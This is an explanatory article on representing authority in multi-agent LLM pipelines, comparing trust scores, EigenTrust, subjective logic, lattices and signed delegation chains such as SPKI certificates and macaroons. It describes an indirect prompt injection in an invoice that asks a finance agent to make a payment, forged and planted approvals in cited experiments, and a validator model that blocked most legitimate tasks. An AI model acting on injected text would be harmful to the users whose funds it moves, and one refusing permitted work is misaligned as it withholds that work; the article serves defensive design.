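# Scalar trust and delegation chains in multi-agent AI systems

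## How authority passes from a user through several agents

Scalar trust and delegation chains are two ways to decide whose requests an AI agent should act on, and with what authority, when a user's task passes through several agents. Under scalar trust, each agent, source or message has a single number or rank for how much others should trust it. A delegation chain is a linked series of grants of authority, one for each handover of the task, that leads from the acting agent back to whoever first held the authority. Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security, which has dealt with programs acting on people's behalf since time-sharing machines. Language models make this problem harder because they choose their actions by reading text, some of which comes from strangers.

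In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a large language model working in a loop. The model plans a step, ordinary software around it (the runtime) carries out the step with a tool, and the result is added to the model's input for the next round. A multi-agent system is two or more agents linked so that each can affect what the others do or know. In a pipeline, the task passes from agent to agent, often starting with an orchestrator that splits up the user's request and delegates the pieces. From conversations with companies, Reid and colleagues judged that by mid-2026 firms still rarely connected agents on purpose. The main exception is coding assistants, as commercial ones already start worker agents for sub-tasks. Some customer-service systems also have a router agent that sends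 each query to a specialist.

A principal is any person, organisation, agent or program that can make requests or hold permissions, and each handover from one principal to the next is a hop. At each hop, the receiving agent has to decide what to do with the message it receives, and often it simply complies. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) names this implicit trust as a key risk, because an agent may accept another agent's instruction or summary without checking whether the sender had the authority to give it.

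### Alice's invoices

The following example extends a scenario from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents get permission to use tools. Alice asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in her inbox. The orchestrator reads the messages and delegates the bookkeeping to a finance agent, which compares the invoices with the company ledger. The finance agent then delegates the last step to a report agent, which writes the summary and emails it to Alice.

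A permission is a right to perform a named action on a named resource. This system has five: inbox:read, ledger:read, ledger:write, mail:send and payments:send. Alice starts the chain with a root grant to the orchestrator. The grant covers inbox:read, ledger:read and mail:send, but she limits mail:send to messages addressed to her. It expires at 18:00 and allows at most two further hops. The handovers to the finance agent and the report agent use both, so the report agent cannot delegate further.

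| Permission | Orchestrator, from Alice | Finance agent, from the orchestrator | Report agent, from the finance agent | Finance agent, from the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inbox:read | yes | no | no | no |
| ledger:read | yes | yes | no | no |
| ledger:write | no | no | no | no |
| mail:send | to Alice only | to Alice only | to Alice only | no |
| payments:send | no | no | no | yes |

Problems can start in the last column. An agent's authority is all the permissions it can exercise, whether its own or delegated to it. The finance agent holds a standing company credential for payments:send. Alice did not supply that credential and her task does not need it, but the agent can still use it while working for her.

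One of the invoices contains a line asking for a payment. If an agent treats that line as an instruction, the prompt injection has succeeded. Safin and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the attacker controls what goes into the model as user input or system instructions, from indirect injection, where the text sits in documents, search results or tool responses that the agent retrieves while working. The line in the invoice is an indirect injection. It is also harder for the finance agent to recognize, because that agent never opens Alice's inbox and would see the request only in a message from the orchestrator, which has a valid grant from Alice. Security engineers call a program in the finance agent's position a potential confused deputy, because it has its own authority and someone who lacks that authority may get the program to use it.

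### Reliability and authority

When the orchestrator's message arrives, the finance agent has to judge how reliable the orchestrator and the invoices it quotes are. This is easy to confuse with a separate question, which is what the orchestrator may ask for and on whose behalf.

Neither reliability nor authority implies the other. The orchestrator may read every amount correctly and still have no right to order a payment. The report agent may write clumsy summaries with an occasional wrong total and still clearly have the right to mail them to Alice. Reliability comes in degrees and varies with the subject, and evidence can raise or lower an estimate of it. Authority covers a particular action for a particular principal, and an agent has it only if someone who held it passed it on.

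Honesty and skill are not enough to determine what an agent should be permitted to do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of an airline whose reservation clerks can make and cancel bookings for passengers they can name, but cannot print a list of reservations. The airline may trust its clerks and still withhold this permission, so that a police request for a passenger list goes to the right level of management.

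Reid and colleagues define trust as a stance that one actor takes towards another, and trustworthiness as the property that warrants it. Trust can rest on direct knowledge of the other party, on a third party who vouches for it, or on its past behaviour. They note that outsiders can manipulate trust based on past behaviour. An agent can behave well for as long as that suits its operator. But even well-founded trust of any of these kinds does not establish that an agent has permission to act. For example, an accountant with a spotless record still cannot sign cheques on an account unless she is a listed signatory.

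Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines whether policy and delegated permissions allow the requested action. Surapani and colleagues stress that authentication does not establish authorization, since an agent may hold a valid token but lack the authority for the request it is making. For example, the finance agent could be certain that a message came from the orchestrator and still not know whether Alice wanted anyone to be paid.

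### Borrowed machinery

Digital signatures are a form of authentication. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) explains how a recipient can use the sender's public key to check who signed a message and whether anyone has altered it since. This check does not show what the signer is permitted to do.

Safin and colleagues tested a pipeline in which a Validator agent approves actions and an Executor agent carries them out. They replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals, and gave it the secret key for signing them. An Executor that checked only the signed token let through the same unsafe actions as one that checked nothing. An Executor that ignored the signature and consulted a separate policy on permitted actions blocked them all. The comparison used one run of 60 tasks per condition, and the result almost follows from the setup, since whoever has the key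 can sign anything. In normal use, where the attacker does not have the key, the signature would still stop forgeries.

Some credentials do not even tie a request to a particular requester. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a standard that lets one service act on a user's account at another, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use, without proving possession of any key. If the orchestrator held all of Alice's permissions in one bearer token and passed it to the report agent, that agent would have access to her inbox as well as her outgoing mail, and so would anyone who stole the token.

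The table above follows a different rule, which Saltzer and Schroeder call least privilege. Under this rule, every program and every user should work with only the permissions the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from a mistake or a break-in. A system can record who has which permission in two main ways. With an access control list, the resource keeps the names of those who may use it, so the ledger would have a list that includes the finance agent. With capabilities, users hold unforgeable tokens, each of which names a resource and carries the right to use it. The finance agent would present its token each time it opened the ledger.

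Lists and tokens achieve little if an agent can bypass them. A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every action before it takes effect. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces a control from the US government's security catalogue, requires the monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation also requires a check on every access. They add that a system which remembers the result of an earlier check must update it when authority changes.

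### Two ways to represent the answer

Suppose the company chooses scalar trust. The runtime labels each piece of content with its author and whether that authorship was verified, and each source has a number, such as 0.9 for the orchestrator and 0.2 for an unknown supplier. Formulas can derive these numbers from past behaviour or from other agents' ratings. An agent then acts only on requests above some threshold. In the ranked version, each instruction has a privilege level, and when two instructions conflict, the one with the higher level wins. Alice's request for a summary outranks a sentence in a supplier's invoice, so the agent should write the summary and leave the payment alone. The scheme is compact because any message can carry a number, even one from a new source, and the company does not have to list in advance every action an agent might attempt. But someone has to decide what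 the numbers measure, and whether a score earned by careful reading should count towards a request to move money.

With a delegation chain, the company records each handover of authority as a grant, listing who gave it, who received it, which permissions it covers, when it ends, how many more handovers are allowed, and which earlier grant it came from. Signed certificates are one format for this. When the report agent asks to send its email, it presents its grant, and the checker traces the chain back through the finance agent and the orchestrator to Alice. The email may go if the recipient is Alice, the time is before 18:00 and no grant allows more than the one it came from. A payment request has no such path back to her. The first grant, or root grant, is the hard part, because people rarely state their wishes in this form. Surapani and colleagues point out that a request such as "summarize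 and send the report" expresses a goal and leaves the model to infer the operations. A person or program must translate Alice's sentence into the root grant, and any error in it passes to every later grant. The chain also doesn't show whether the supplier's figures are right.

### What a representation has to do

Authority should never grow as the task moves away from Alice, so a delegated grant may narrow the grant it comes from but never widen it. This rule is called attenuation. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), Dantuluri and Sundi, whose employer VotalAI sells access control for agents, simulated 2,000 delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. When agents passed one broad bearer credential from one to the next, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions. When its grant was limited to its sub-task, it could reach 1.5 on average, though that figure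 mostly reflects how small the simulated sub-tasks were. The 8,100 figure is more informative because the number of actions exposed by a broad credential grows with every tool a company adds.

Alice may also change her mind at three o'clock and revoke her grant, which means withdrawing it before it would otherwise end. The revocation has to reach the finance and report agents as well as the orchestrator. Reid and colleagues describe supervisors that stop while the sub-agents they started carry on with nobody watching. Saltzer and Schroeder had already noted that if an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it, letting that person finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting them off at once may badly disrupt their work. Expiry times only partly solve the problem. If the summary goes out at 15:00, the report agent's mail:send permission stays valid for another three hours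 with no task left to justify it, an example of what Surapani and colleagues call authorization decay.

If a wrong email goes out, the company will want to know which agent caused it and who authorised that agent to act. Reid and colleagues treat these as separate problems, causal attribution and principal attribution. A log of actions and messages may be enough for causal attribution. Principal attribution fails, for example, when several people's agents act through one service account, because an investigator can trace the email only to the account. A useful representation would therefore keep Alice's name attached to the work through all three agents.

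Finally, the component that decides whether to allow an action, which may be a reference monitor or the model itself, must be able to interpret how authority is represented. A monitor can compare two numbers or check a list of grants exactly, whereas a model reads the number or grant as text in its input, next to the invoice. In many systems, the model's reading is the only check. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three common toolkits for building agents, running a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None had built-in authorization or limits on delegation, and none claims to be an authorization system. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, met some of Dantuluri and Sundi's requirements but did not narrow authority from hop to hop. They conclude that the model should make no decisions about access, because an attacker who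 controlled the model would then control access too. Surapani and colleagues also want the final decision made outside the model, but they see value in a model that has learned which instructions take precedence, because it proposes fewer unauthorized actions.

Models can also refuse too often. In a second experiment, Safin and colleagues left the Validator's model in place, switched off the Executor's checks and planted a fake approval in a document that the pipeline retrieved. The model approved none of the unsafe tasks, but it also blocked 59 per cent of the legitimate ones, apparently because it treated everything that came with the fake approval as suspect.

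## Trust as a number or a rank

The most direct source for an agent's trust score is the agent's own record. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for controlling what agents can do with their tools, starts every agent at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A normal outcome raises the score t to t + 0.01 × (1 − t), while an anomalous outcome cuts it to 0.7 × t. Three anomalies in a row take an agent from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses its permission to write after the second anomaly, and after the third the system revokes all its permissions and isolates it. An agent that falls to 0.56 after one anomaly needs 79 normal outcomes in a row to return to 0.8.

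*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) uses trust scores to help decide which of two agents' conflicting claims a shared memory should keep. The basic score is the share of an agent's past claims that turned out to be right, or 0.5 for an agent with no history. Nine right out of ten is weaker evidence than ninety out of a hundred, so for high-stakes decisions the score is the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is about 0.60 for the first record and 0.83 for the second.

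The scores also drift back towards 0.5, halving the distance every 30 days. An agent at 0.9 that is inactive for 30 days falls to 0.7, and one at 0.1 rises to 0.3. This makes sense for an estimate of accuracy, because the agent may have changed since the evidence was collected. It would be an odd rule for permissions, since an agent could regain them by doing nothing.

### EigenTrust

Often the deciding agent has no record to go on. It can ask other agents for ratings, but then it has to decide how much to count each one. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed weighting each rating by the rater's own score. They designed the algorithm for file-sharing networks, where malicious members distributed fake files.

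Suppose the three agents in Alice's invoice pipeline have rated one another, adding a point for each satisfactory exchange and subtracting one for each bad one. The orchestrator has given the finance agent a total of 8 and the report agent 2. The finance agent has given the other two 5 each. The report agent has given the orchestrator 6 and the finance agent −3.

EigenTrust first sets negative totals to zero, then divides each agent's totals by their sum so that they add up to 1. This prevents a malicious agent from giving its friends arbitrarily high ratings. The orchestrator gives 0.8 to the finance agent and 0.2 to the report agent. The finance agent gives 0.5 to each of the others, and the report agent gives 1 to the orchestrator.

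Write c(j, i) for the share that agent j gives to agent i, and t(i) for agent i's score. Each round replaces every score with

new t(i) = (1 − a) × [c(1, i) × t(1) + … + c(n, i) × t(n)] + a × p(i)

Here p divides one unit of trust among the agents that the designers trust from the start, and a sets how much those agents count. Suppose a = 0.2 and the orchestrator is the only pre-trusted agent, with a starting score of 1. In the first round, the finance agent gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64 and the report agent gets 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.16. The orchestrator gets only the 0.2 from p, because no other agent has a score yet to support it.

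| Round | Orchestrator | Finance agent | Report agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.640 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.584 | 0.128 | 0.288 |
| 3 | 0.482 | 0.374 | 0.145 |
| Final | 0.486 | 0.311 | 0.202 |

An agent's final score is the fraction of time that a visitor who keeps moving from agent to agent would spend with it. Four times out of five, the visitor chooses the next agent in proportion to the current agent's ratings, and otherwise jumps back to a pre-trusted agent.

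In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, scores in a network of 1,000 members settled in fewer than ten rounds. The algorithm reduced bad downloads even when up to 70 per cent of the members colluded. This depends on the pre-trusted members, who keep the visitor from getting stuck inside a group of colluders who praise only each other. The protection weakens if a pre-trusted member belongs to such a group.

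The final scores always add up to one, so they rank the agents without measuring how good any of them is. If every total in the example shrank to a tenth, the final scores would stay the same. In a network of 1,000 agents the average score is 0.001, so a rule such as "act on requests from anyone above 0.9" would be useless. The report agent's bad experiences with the finance agent also don't affect the scores, because a total of −3 counts the same as no interactions.

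### Passing an opinion along a chain

Subjective logic records how much evidence supports a score. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) gives the opinion for p good observations and n bad ones as (p, n, 2) divided by p + n + 2. An agent nobody has dealt with gets (0, 0, 1), while one with a long and evenly mixed record gets something close to (0.5, 0.5, 0), although a single score might put both at 0.5.

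Suppose the orchestrator has followed the finance agent's advice 18 times, 16 of them with good results. Its opinion of the finance agent as an adviser is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The finance agent has seen 14 good summaries and 4 bad ones from the report agent, so its opinion of the report agent as a writer is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The orchestrator has never used the report agent and asks the finance agent about it. The discounting rule multiplies the adviser's belief and disbelief by the orchestrator's belief in the adviser, and everything left over becomes uncertainty:

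- belief: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- disbelief: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- uncertainty: 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

The orchestrator's resulting opinion is (0.56, 0.16, 0.28), which it would also have formed from about four good summaries and one bad one. Distrust of the adviser increases uncertainty, not disbelief, so praise from a known liar leaves the listener with no opinion.

The orchestrator's opinion is about the quality of the finance agent's recommendations, and subjective logic calls this kind of trust referral trust. The finance agent's opinion is about how well the report agent does a job, which is functional trust. A chain is valid only if its last link is functional trust and every earlier link is referral trust. An agent that reconciles ledgers well may still be a poor judge of other agents, so the orchestrator would need separate evidence of the finance agent's judgment.

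Škorić and colleagues point out that the discounting rule handles evidence strangely. In the example, the orchestrator's uncertainty can never fall below 0.2, so even an unlimited number of good summaries seen by the finance agent would count only as much as eight the orchestrator saw itself. The result also depends on whether evidence is pooled before or after discounting. Suppose the finance agent has two separate batches of experience, each with 14 good summaries and 4 bad. If it pools them before reporting, the orchestrator's uncertainty is 0.24. If it reports them separately and the orchestrator pools them, the uncertainty is 0.16. Škorić and colleagues propose multiplying the amounts of evidence by the weight instead, which makes the order irrelevant. With a weight of 0.8, 14 good and 4 bad observations become 11.2 and 3.2.

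A simpler method is to multiply the trust values along a path. *Trust transitivity in social networks* (Richters and Peixoto, 2010) does this, treating trust as a probability. If every hop in Alice's pipeline has a value of 0.9, her trust is 0.9 in the orchestrator, 0.81 in the finance agent and 0.729 in the report agent, which is the third hop. A fourth hop would lower it to 0.656. If sending mail requires a trust value of at least 0.7, adding an agent that only forwards messages would stop Alice's summary from going out, even though her wishes have not changed.

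Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the links fail independently. If all three agents run on the same language model and the same trick fools all of them, the chance that none of them fails is closer to 0.9 than to 0.729.

When several routes connect two members of a network, the trust value depends on which route is used or how the routes are combined. In an example from Richters and Peixoto, one person's trust in another is 0.54 along the best path, which goes through two intermediaries, but 0.18 if she asks the second intermediary directly. Their preferred method, which averages over everyone who knows the target, gives about 0.4. They also show that in large, sparsely connected networks, the average trust between two randomly chosen members shrinks to zero unless some links have a trust of exactly 1.

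### Whether trust is transitive

All these methods assume that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A has some reason to trust C. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) lists this as a standard property of online trust, with some trust lost at each step. It also describes trust as specific to a context, which makes the first property harder to apply.

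Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, gives a counterexample. A driver trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Bob sends her to Carol, who has always looked after his car very well. But Carol does so because she is attracted to Bob, and the driver gets worse service. Bob was right to trust Carol, and his recommendation was honest.

Separating referral trust from functional trust does not help here. The driver trusts Bob's recommendations and Bob trusts Carol's repairs, so the chain is valid in subjective logic, but Bob's evidence was only about how Carol treats him. Similarly, an agent could behave well towards an orchestrator that rates it and carelessly towards everyone else.

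Christianson worries more about control. If trust passes along automatically, Bob's decision to trust an attacker makes the driver trust that attacker too, without her consent and perhaps without her knowledge. Christianson and Harbison (1997) had already argued in *Why isn't trust transitive?* that an account of trust need not accept this. Christianson distinguishes trust from reliance, which does pass along. If Alice relies on the orchestrator and the orchestrator relies on the report agent, Alice relies on the report agent too, even if she has never heard of it.

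The two camps are partly answering different questions. When used to estimate reliability, transitivity is an empirical assumption that may hold in one network and fail in another. Kamvar and colleagues assume that members who share honest files also give honest ratings, which is plausible for ordinary members but is an assumption a patient attacker would exploit. Richters and Peixoto concede that no trust metric is "correct" or "wrong", because there is no consensus on how trust spreads. Transitivity looks hard to defend as a way of passing on authority, though, since even well-founded trust in an agent does not give it permission to act.

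### From a score to a decision

Applying a fixed threshold is the simplest way to turn a trust score into a decision, but it treats harmless and dangerous actions alike. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, proposes dividing trust by risk and comparing the ratio with two thresholds. If the ratio is above the upper threshold, the agent acts on its own. If it is between the two, the agent has to ask the user, and if it is below the lower one, the system blocks the action.

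Their formula calculates trust by multiplying five estimates: the reliability of the information's source, the model's confidence, the consistency of its answers across repeated attempts, the trustworthiness of the tool, and the safety of what the tool will return. Five estimates of 0.9 therefore give a trust score of only 0.59. Risk is the largest of three estimates, which cover how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far any damage could spread, so an irreversible action counts as risky even if it involves no private data.

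Shi and colleagues work through an incident from December 2025. An agent built into a phone had been tapping the screen at superhuman speed to buy tickets, and platforms including WeChat and Alipay reportedly froze users' accounts because the taps looked like a bot's. Shi and colleagues put trust at 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and risk at 0.9. The ratio of trust to risk is 0.2, below their threshold of 1.2, so their system would have blocked the taps. But with risk at 0.9, the agent could not have acted alone at any level of trust, because even perfect trust gives a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11.

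Choosing such figures well is difficult, but numbers have advantages. They condense a long, messy record into something an agent can use immediately and adjust slightly after each new observation. They also help when two agents disagree. On a synthetic benchmark, Jlassi and colleagues compared their full scoring rule with a version that held every agent's trust at 0.5. The full rule settled 58 per cent of the conflicts and got 69 per cent of those right, while the fixed-trust version settled 33 per cent and got 63 per cent of those right. On real rumours from Twitter, where the evidence was short and noisy, trust scores contributed little.

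### Why one number cannot stand for a set of permissions

If the rule divides trust by risk, an action with a fixed risk still has a fixed threshold on trust, because requiring trust ÷ risk to be at least θ is the same as requiring trust to be at least θ × risk. Suppose the company sets such thresholds for the five permissions in the invoice example.

| Score | Permissions it unlocks |
|---|---|
| below 0.70 | none |
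| 0.70 or more | mail:send |
| 0.80 or more | mail:send, ledger:read |
| 0.90 or more | mail:send, ledger:read, inbox:read |
| 0.95 or more | mail:send, ledger:read, inbox:read, ledger:write |
| 0.99 or more | all five |

This works surprisingly well for Alice's task. Multiplying by 0.9 at each step of the pipeline gives the orchestrator a score of 0.9, the finance agent 0.81 and the report agent 0.729. These scores give each agent almost the same permissions as Alice's grants, but a score of 0.729 allows mail to anyone, while Alice allowed mail only to herself. The company could treat "mail to Alice" as a separate action with its own threshold.

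The scheme works because Alice's pipeline is a single chain in which authority only narrows. The report agent's permissions are a subset of the finance agent's, which are a subset of the orchestrator's. Fixed thresholds can only produce nested sets like these, because raising a score can add permissions but never remove any. With five permissions, a score rising from 0 to 1 crosses five thresholds, so it can produce at most six sets, counting the empty one, out of 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. With n permissions, it can produce at most n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible sets, which for 20 permissions means 21 out of 1,048,576. Ranks have the same problem if a system uses them to grant permissions, and so do the privilege levels that some developers train models to follow, if used in this way.

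Now suppose the company adds an intake agent whose only job is to pull invoices from Alice's inbox. It needs only inbox:read, but that requires a score of at least 0.9, which also unlocks ledger:read and mail:send. The agent most exposed to text from strangers can now read the company's ledger and send email. If the company keeps the agent's score below 0.9, the agent cannot do its job. The finance agent's standing permission to make payments is worse, because the score that unlocks payments:send also unlocks the other four permissions.

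Reordering the thresholds does not help. The intake agent should have inbox:read without mail:send, so its score must reach the inbox threshold but not the mail threshold, which means the inbox threshold must be lower. The report agent should have mail:send without inbox:read, so the mail threshold must be lower. These requirements contradict each other. Whenever each of two agents needs a permission the other should not have, any single score gives one of them too much or too little access.

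The company could avoid this problem by setting different thresholds for different agents or tasks, but then the thresholds themselves specify what each agent may do, and the score adds little. Shi and colleagues' formula partly avoids the problem in this way, since its trust figure depends on the tool the agent requests and its threshold can depend on the context.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested what happens when an agent has a trust level for another agent but no clear limit on what that trust covers. One agent held sensitive data and another asked it for help, for example with the total payroll cost of a project team. The experimenters set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran 1,488 exchanges across 19 scenarios, using DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT and Llama-3-8B models. Higher trust led the agents to complete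 more tasks, but also to disclose more than the task required, such as individual details when a total was enough.

Some increase in disclosure was to be expected, because the experiment's trust level adjusts how strictly the agent refuses and how much detail it gives. Still, the design resembles what many companies would do with a trust score. Its fault is that one setting controls both cooperation and access. The payroll request needed both an agent willing to help and a rule that only the total could leave the database.

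### Several scores instead of one

An obvious fix is to keep a separate score for each kind of work. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) describe one agent that has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate, and another that has done only 50 debugging tasks but also 30 expert-reviewed security audits. With a single score, the first agent would probably get the next security audit. They propose giving each agent a separate reputation card for each type of task, so that the debugging card does not count towards an audit. They have not tested the proposal, but the reasoning about competence is sound. They also suggest giving agents with better reputations more access to data and tools, which again treats reliability as if it were authority.

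Separate scores allow more permission sets. If the company has one score for communication, covering inbox:read and mail:send, and another for finance, covering the remaining three permissions, the first can produce three sets and the second four, for 3 × 4 = 12 combinations instead of the 6 a single score allows. The intake agent and the report agent still conflict because both permissions they differ on fall under communication. Splitting the communication score in two resolves the conflict and gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations. Giving each of the five permissions its own score allows all 32.

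*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) gives each agent a reputation vector with hundreds of components. The algorithm resembles EigenTrust, except that reputation passes from one agent to another only in the subject of their interaction. In a simplified version with two subjects, an agent might have 0.9 for bookkeeping and 0.2 for writing. If it hires another agent for a writing job, it can pass on some of its writing reputation but none of its bookkeeping reputation. When a user types a request for an agent, the system turns it into a vector of the same kind and ranks agents by the dot product of that vector with their reputation vectors, so agents with a strong reputation in the right subject rank highest.

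On a benchmark of 50 agents in eight fields, up to 98 per cent of the top five results were relevant when the agents had many recorded interactions, and 78 per cent when they had few. Fake identities and rings of agents voting for each other reduced relevance by at most four percentage points. The benchmark is small, but it fairly tests the system's purpose, which is to find a suitable agent rather than to control access.

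*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls access to capabilities with a vector of five scores, for factual reliability, behaviour, adherence to role, social accountability and institutional governance. The design addresses a weakness of using a single behaviour score, which lets an agent that stays agreeable keep every capability whose threshold is at or below its score, even if its factual claims have become worthless. In the five-score system, a fall in factual reliability also lowers the other four scores. To use a capability, an agent needs a high enough combined score and must also meet a minimum on each score that the capability depends on.

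An agent whose factual reliability collapses will provably lose its high-risk capabilities however well it behaves, and a numerical simulation gives the same result. Both results assume that the system has an informative check on factual reliability. For language models, this check may be the hardest part, since a model can be confidently wrong.

A much older solution combines security levels with categories. In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning showed how such labels can form a lattice, a structure in which some labels rank above others and some pairs have no order. Each label has a level, such as internal or confidential, and a set of categories, such as mail or finance. One label ranks above another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. "Confidential, mail" and "confidential, finance" therefore have no order, which is impossible for two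 numbers on one scale.

Any two labels in a lattice also have a lowest label that ranks at least as high as both. The system finds it by taking the higher level and merging the categories. If the report agent combines an invoice labelled "confidential, mail" with a ledger entry labelled "internal, finance", the summary becomes "confidential, mail and finance" and may go only to someone with clearance for all of that. Denning's model governs where information may flow and a permission governs an action, but a company could use the same labels for both. L levels and k categories give L × 2ᵏ possible labels, so the categories account for nearly all the variety. If each of the five permissions had its own category, the categories alone would distinguish all 32 combinations.

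A vector with one score per permission also reduces to a permission list. The system compares each score with the threshold for that permission, and the five yes-or-no answers form a column of the permission table from the invoice example. If the inbox threshold is 0.9, a score of 0.91 has the same effect as a score of 0.97. The resulting list lacks the most useful entries in a grant, such as who gave the permission and when it ends. If the score for payments:send rises past its threshold, from 0.98 to 0.99, after a run of good work, the agent gains the right to make payments without anyone having decided to give it.

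### A score as a gate within a grant

A trust score can be useful without defining an agent's permissions. The system can allow an action only if it is in the agent's grant and the agent's score is high enough at that moment. The score can then only take permissions away. Alice's orchestrator has three permissions from her, and a falling score could reduce these to two, one or none, but even a perfect score would not add payments:send. The sets of permissions available at different scores are still nested, so the system may withdraw permissions in an unhelpful order. This can leave work unfinished, but it can't give the agent excess authority.

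*AGENTCAP* uses its score in this way, on top of separately granted capabilities. In a test of 23 configurations, the system isolated a misbehaving agent after one to ten anomalies, depending on the settings. The one legitimate request in each trial went through in every configuration, but this is only weak evidence that the gate rarely blocks legitimate work.

An attacker might also be able to use the gate against the agent's owner. *AGENTCAP* counts a denied request as an anomaly. If an attacker uses an invoice to trick the finance agent into attempting three forbidden payments, the system blocks all three and then isolates the agent, so Alice does not get her summary. The gate can also let a harmful action through if the agent has permission to take it, because the score falls only after something has gone wrong. A finance agent with payments:send and a clean record would pass the gate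 the first time an attacker tricked it this way, and the payment would go through before its score fell.

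## Signed delegation chains

A grant counts as evidence only if the component checking it can determine who issued it and whether anyone has altered it. A company that runs all its own agents can keep their grants in a database and look them up. Checking a grant is harder when the report agent presents it to an outside mail server with no record of the finance agent or the orchestrator. The server then needs a grant it can verify itself, ideally starting with only Alice's public key. Engineers have built such tokens since the 1990s, and most proposals for AI agents reuse those designs.

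### Certificates that authorise a key

A certificate is a signed statement about a public key. Most certificates in the 1990s linked a key to a name, and a server then looked the name up in its own list of permissions. Ellison, Frantz and colleagues (1999), in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, objected that a server almost never needs the name. It needs to know whether whoever holds the key may do what they are asking. Going through a name also gives an attacker two issuers to subvert, one who attaches permissions to names and one who attaches names to keys. Their SPKI/SDSI certificates link a permission directly to a key, using five fields:

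- **Issuer:** the key that grants the permission.
- **Subject:** the key that receives it.
- **Delegation:** true if the subject may pass the permission on, and false otherwise.
- **Authorization:** what the subject may do.
- **Validity:** when the permission starts and ends.

A checker can reduce two linked certificates to one with this rule:

⟨I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁⟩ + ⟨I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂⟩ → ⟨I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂⟩

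The rule applies only if the subject of the first certificate is the issuer of the second (S₁ = I₂), the first allows delegation (D₁ is true), and their permissions and validity periods both overlap.

Suppose Alice's certificate grants the orchestrator inbox:read, ledger:read and mail:send to Alice until 18:00. The orchestrator then issues the finance agent a certificate for ledger:read, mail:send to Alice and payments:send until 20:00. The two certificates reduce to one from Alice to the finance agent for ledger:read and mail:send to Alice, ending at 18:00. The payment permission and the extra two hours drop out because Alice's certificate does not grant them. With a longer chain, the checker applies the rule repeatedly until one certificate remains.

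The chain still needs a starting point, so each server keeps its own list, with "Self" as the issuer. Ellison and colleagues give the example of a firewall around a US military network. With a conventional access list, the firewall would have to store the names of everyone who may enter, plus further lists of who may edit which entries. With certificates, it stores a single entry that lets the Secretary of Defense delegate all access. The Secretary issues certificates to subordinates, who issue their own, down to an enlisted man who may use one protocol but may not delegate that permission.

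The designers disagreed about the delegation field. Some wanted a number that limited further hops, like the two in Alice's root grant. The group rejected this because nobody can predict the right depth, and because a depth limit doesn't stop one holder from delegating to a thousand others. Others wanted no control over delegation at all, because a holder who may not delegate can still lend out the private key or run a proxy that makes requests for someone else. This objection has some force for AI agents. The report agent cannot pass on its mail permission, but it could send an email whenever another agent asks it to.

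### Macaroons

In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) replaced signatures with keyed hashes, which are much faster to compute. A keyed hash takes a secret key and a message and produces a short string that nobody can compute without the key. On their test server, computing a keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds, computing an RSA signature took 458, and generating a new RSA key pair took 54,000.

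Suppose the mail server issues Alice a macaroon for her own account. It picks a secret root key k and a random identifier, and computes the first hash, s₀. Alice's software then adds three conditions, or caveats, before giving the token to the orchestrator:

- s₀ = H(k, identifier)
- s₁ = H(s₀, "the action is mail:send")
- s₂ = H(s₁, "the recipient is Alice")
- s₃ = H(s₂, "the time is before 18:00")

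Each result becomes the key for the next hash. The orchestrator receives the identifier, the three caveats and s₃, but none of the earlier values. It can add a caveat such as "no attachments" without contacting the mail server, by computing s₄ = H(s₃, "no attachments") and passing on s₄ in place of s₃.

The next agent can't undo the change. If it deletes the words "no attachments", the mail server recomputes the hashes from k for the remaining caveats and gets s₃, which doesn't match the s₄ in the token. To repair the token, the agent would need s₃, but it can't recover s₃ from s₄ because the output of a keyed hash doesn't reveal the key. The orchestrator keeps its own copy with s₃, so the new caveat restricts only the agents further along the chain.

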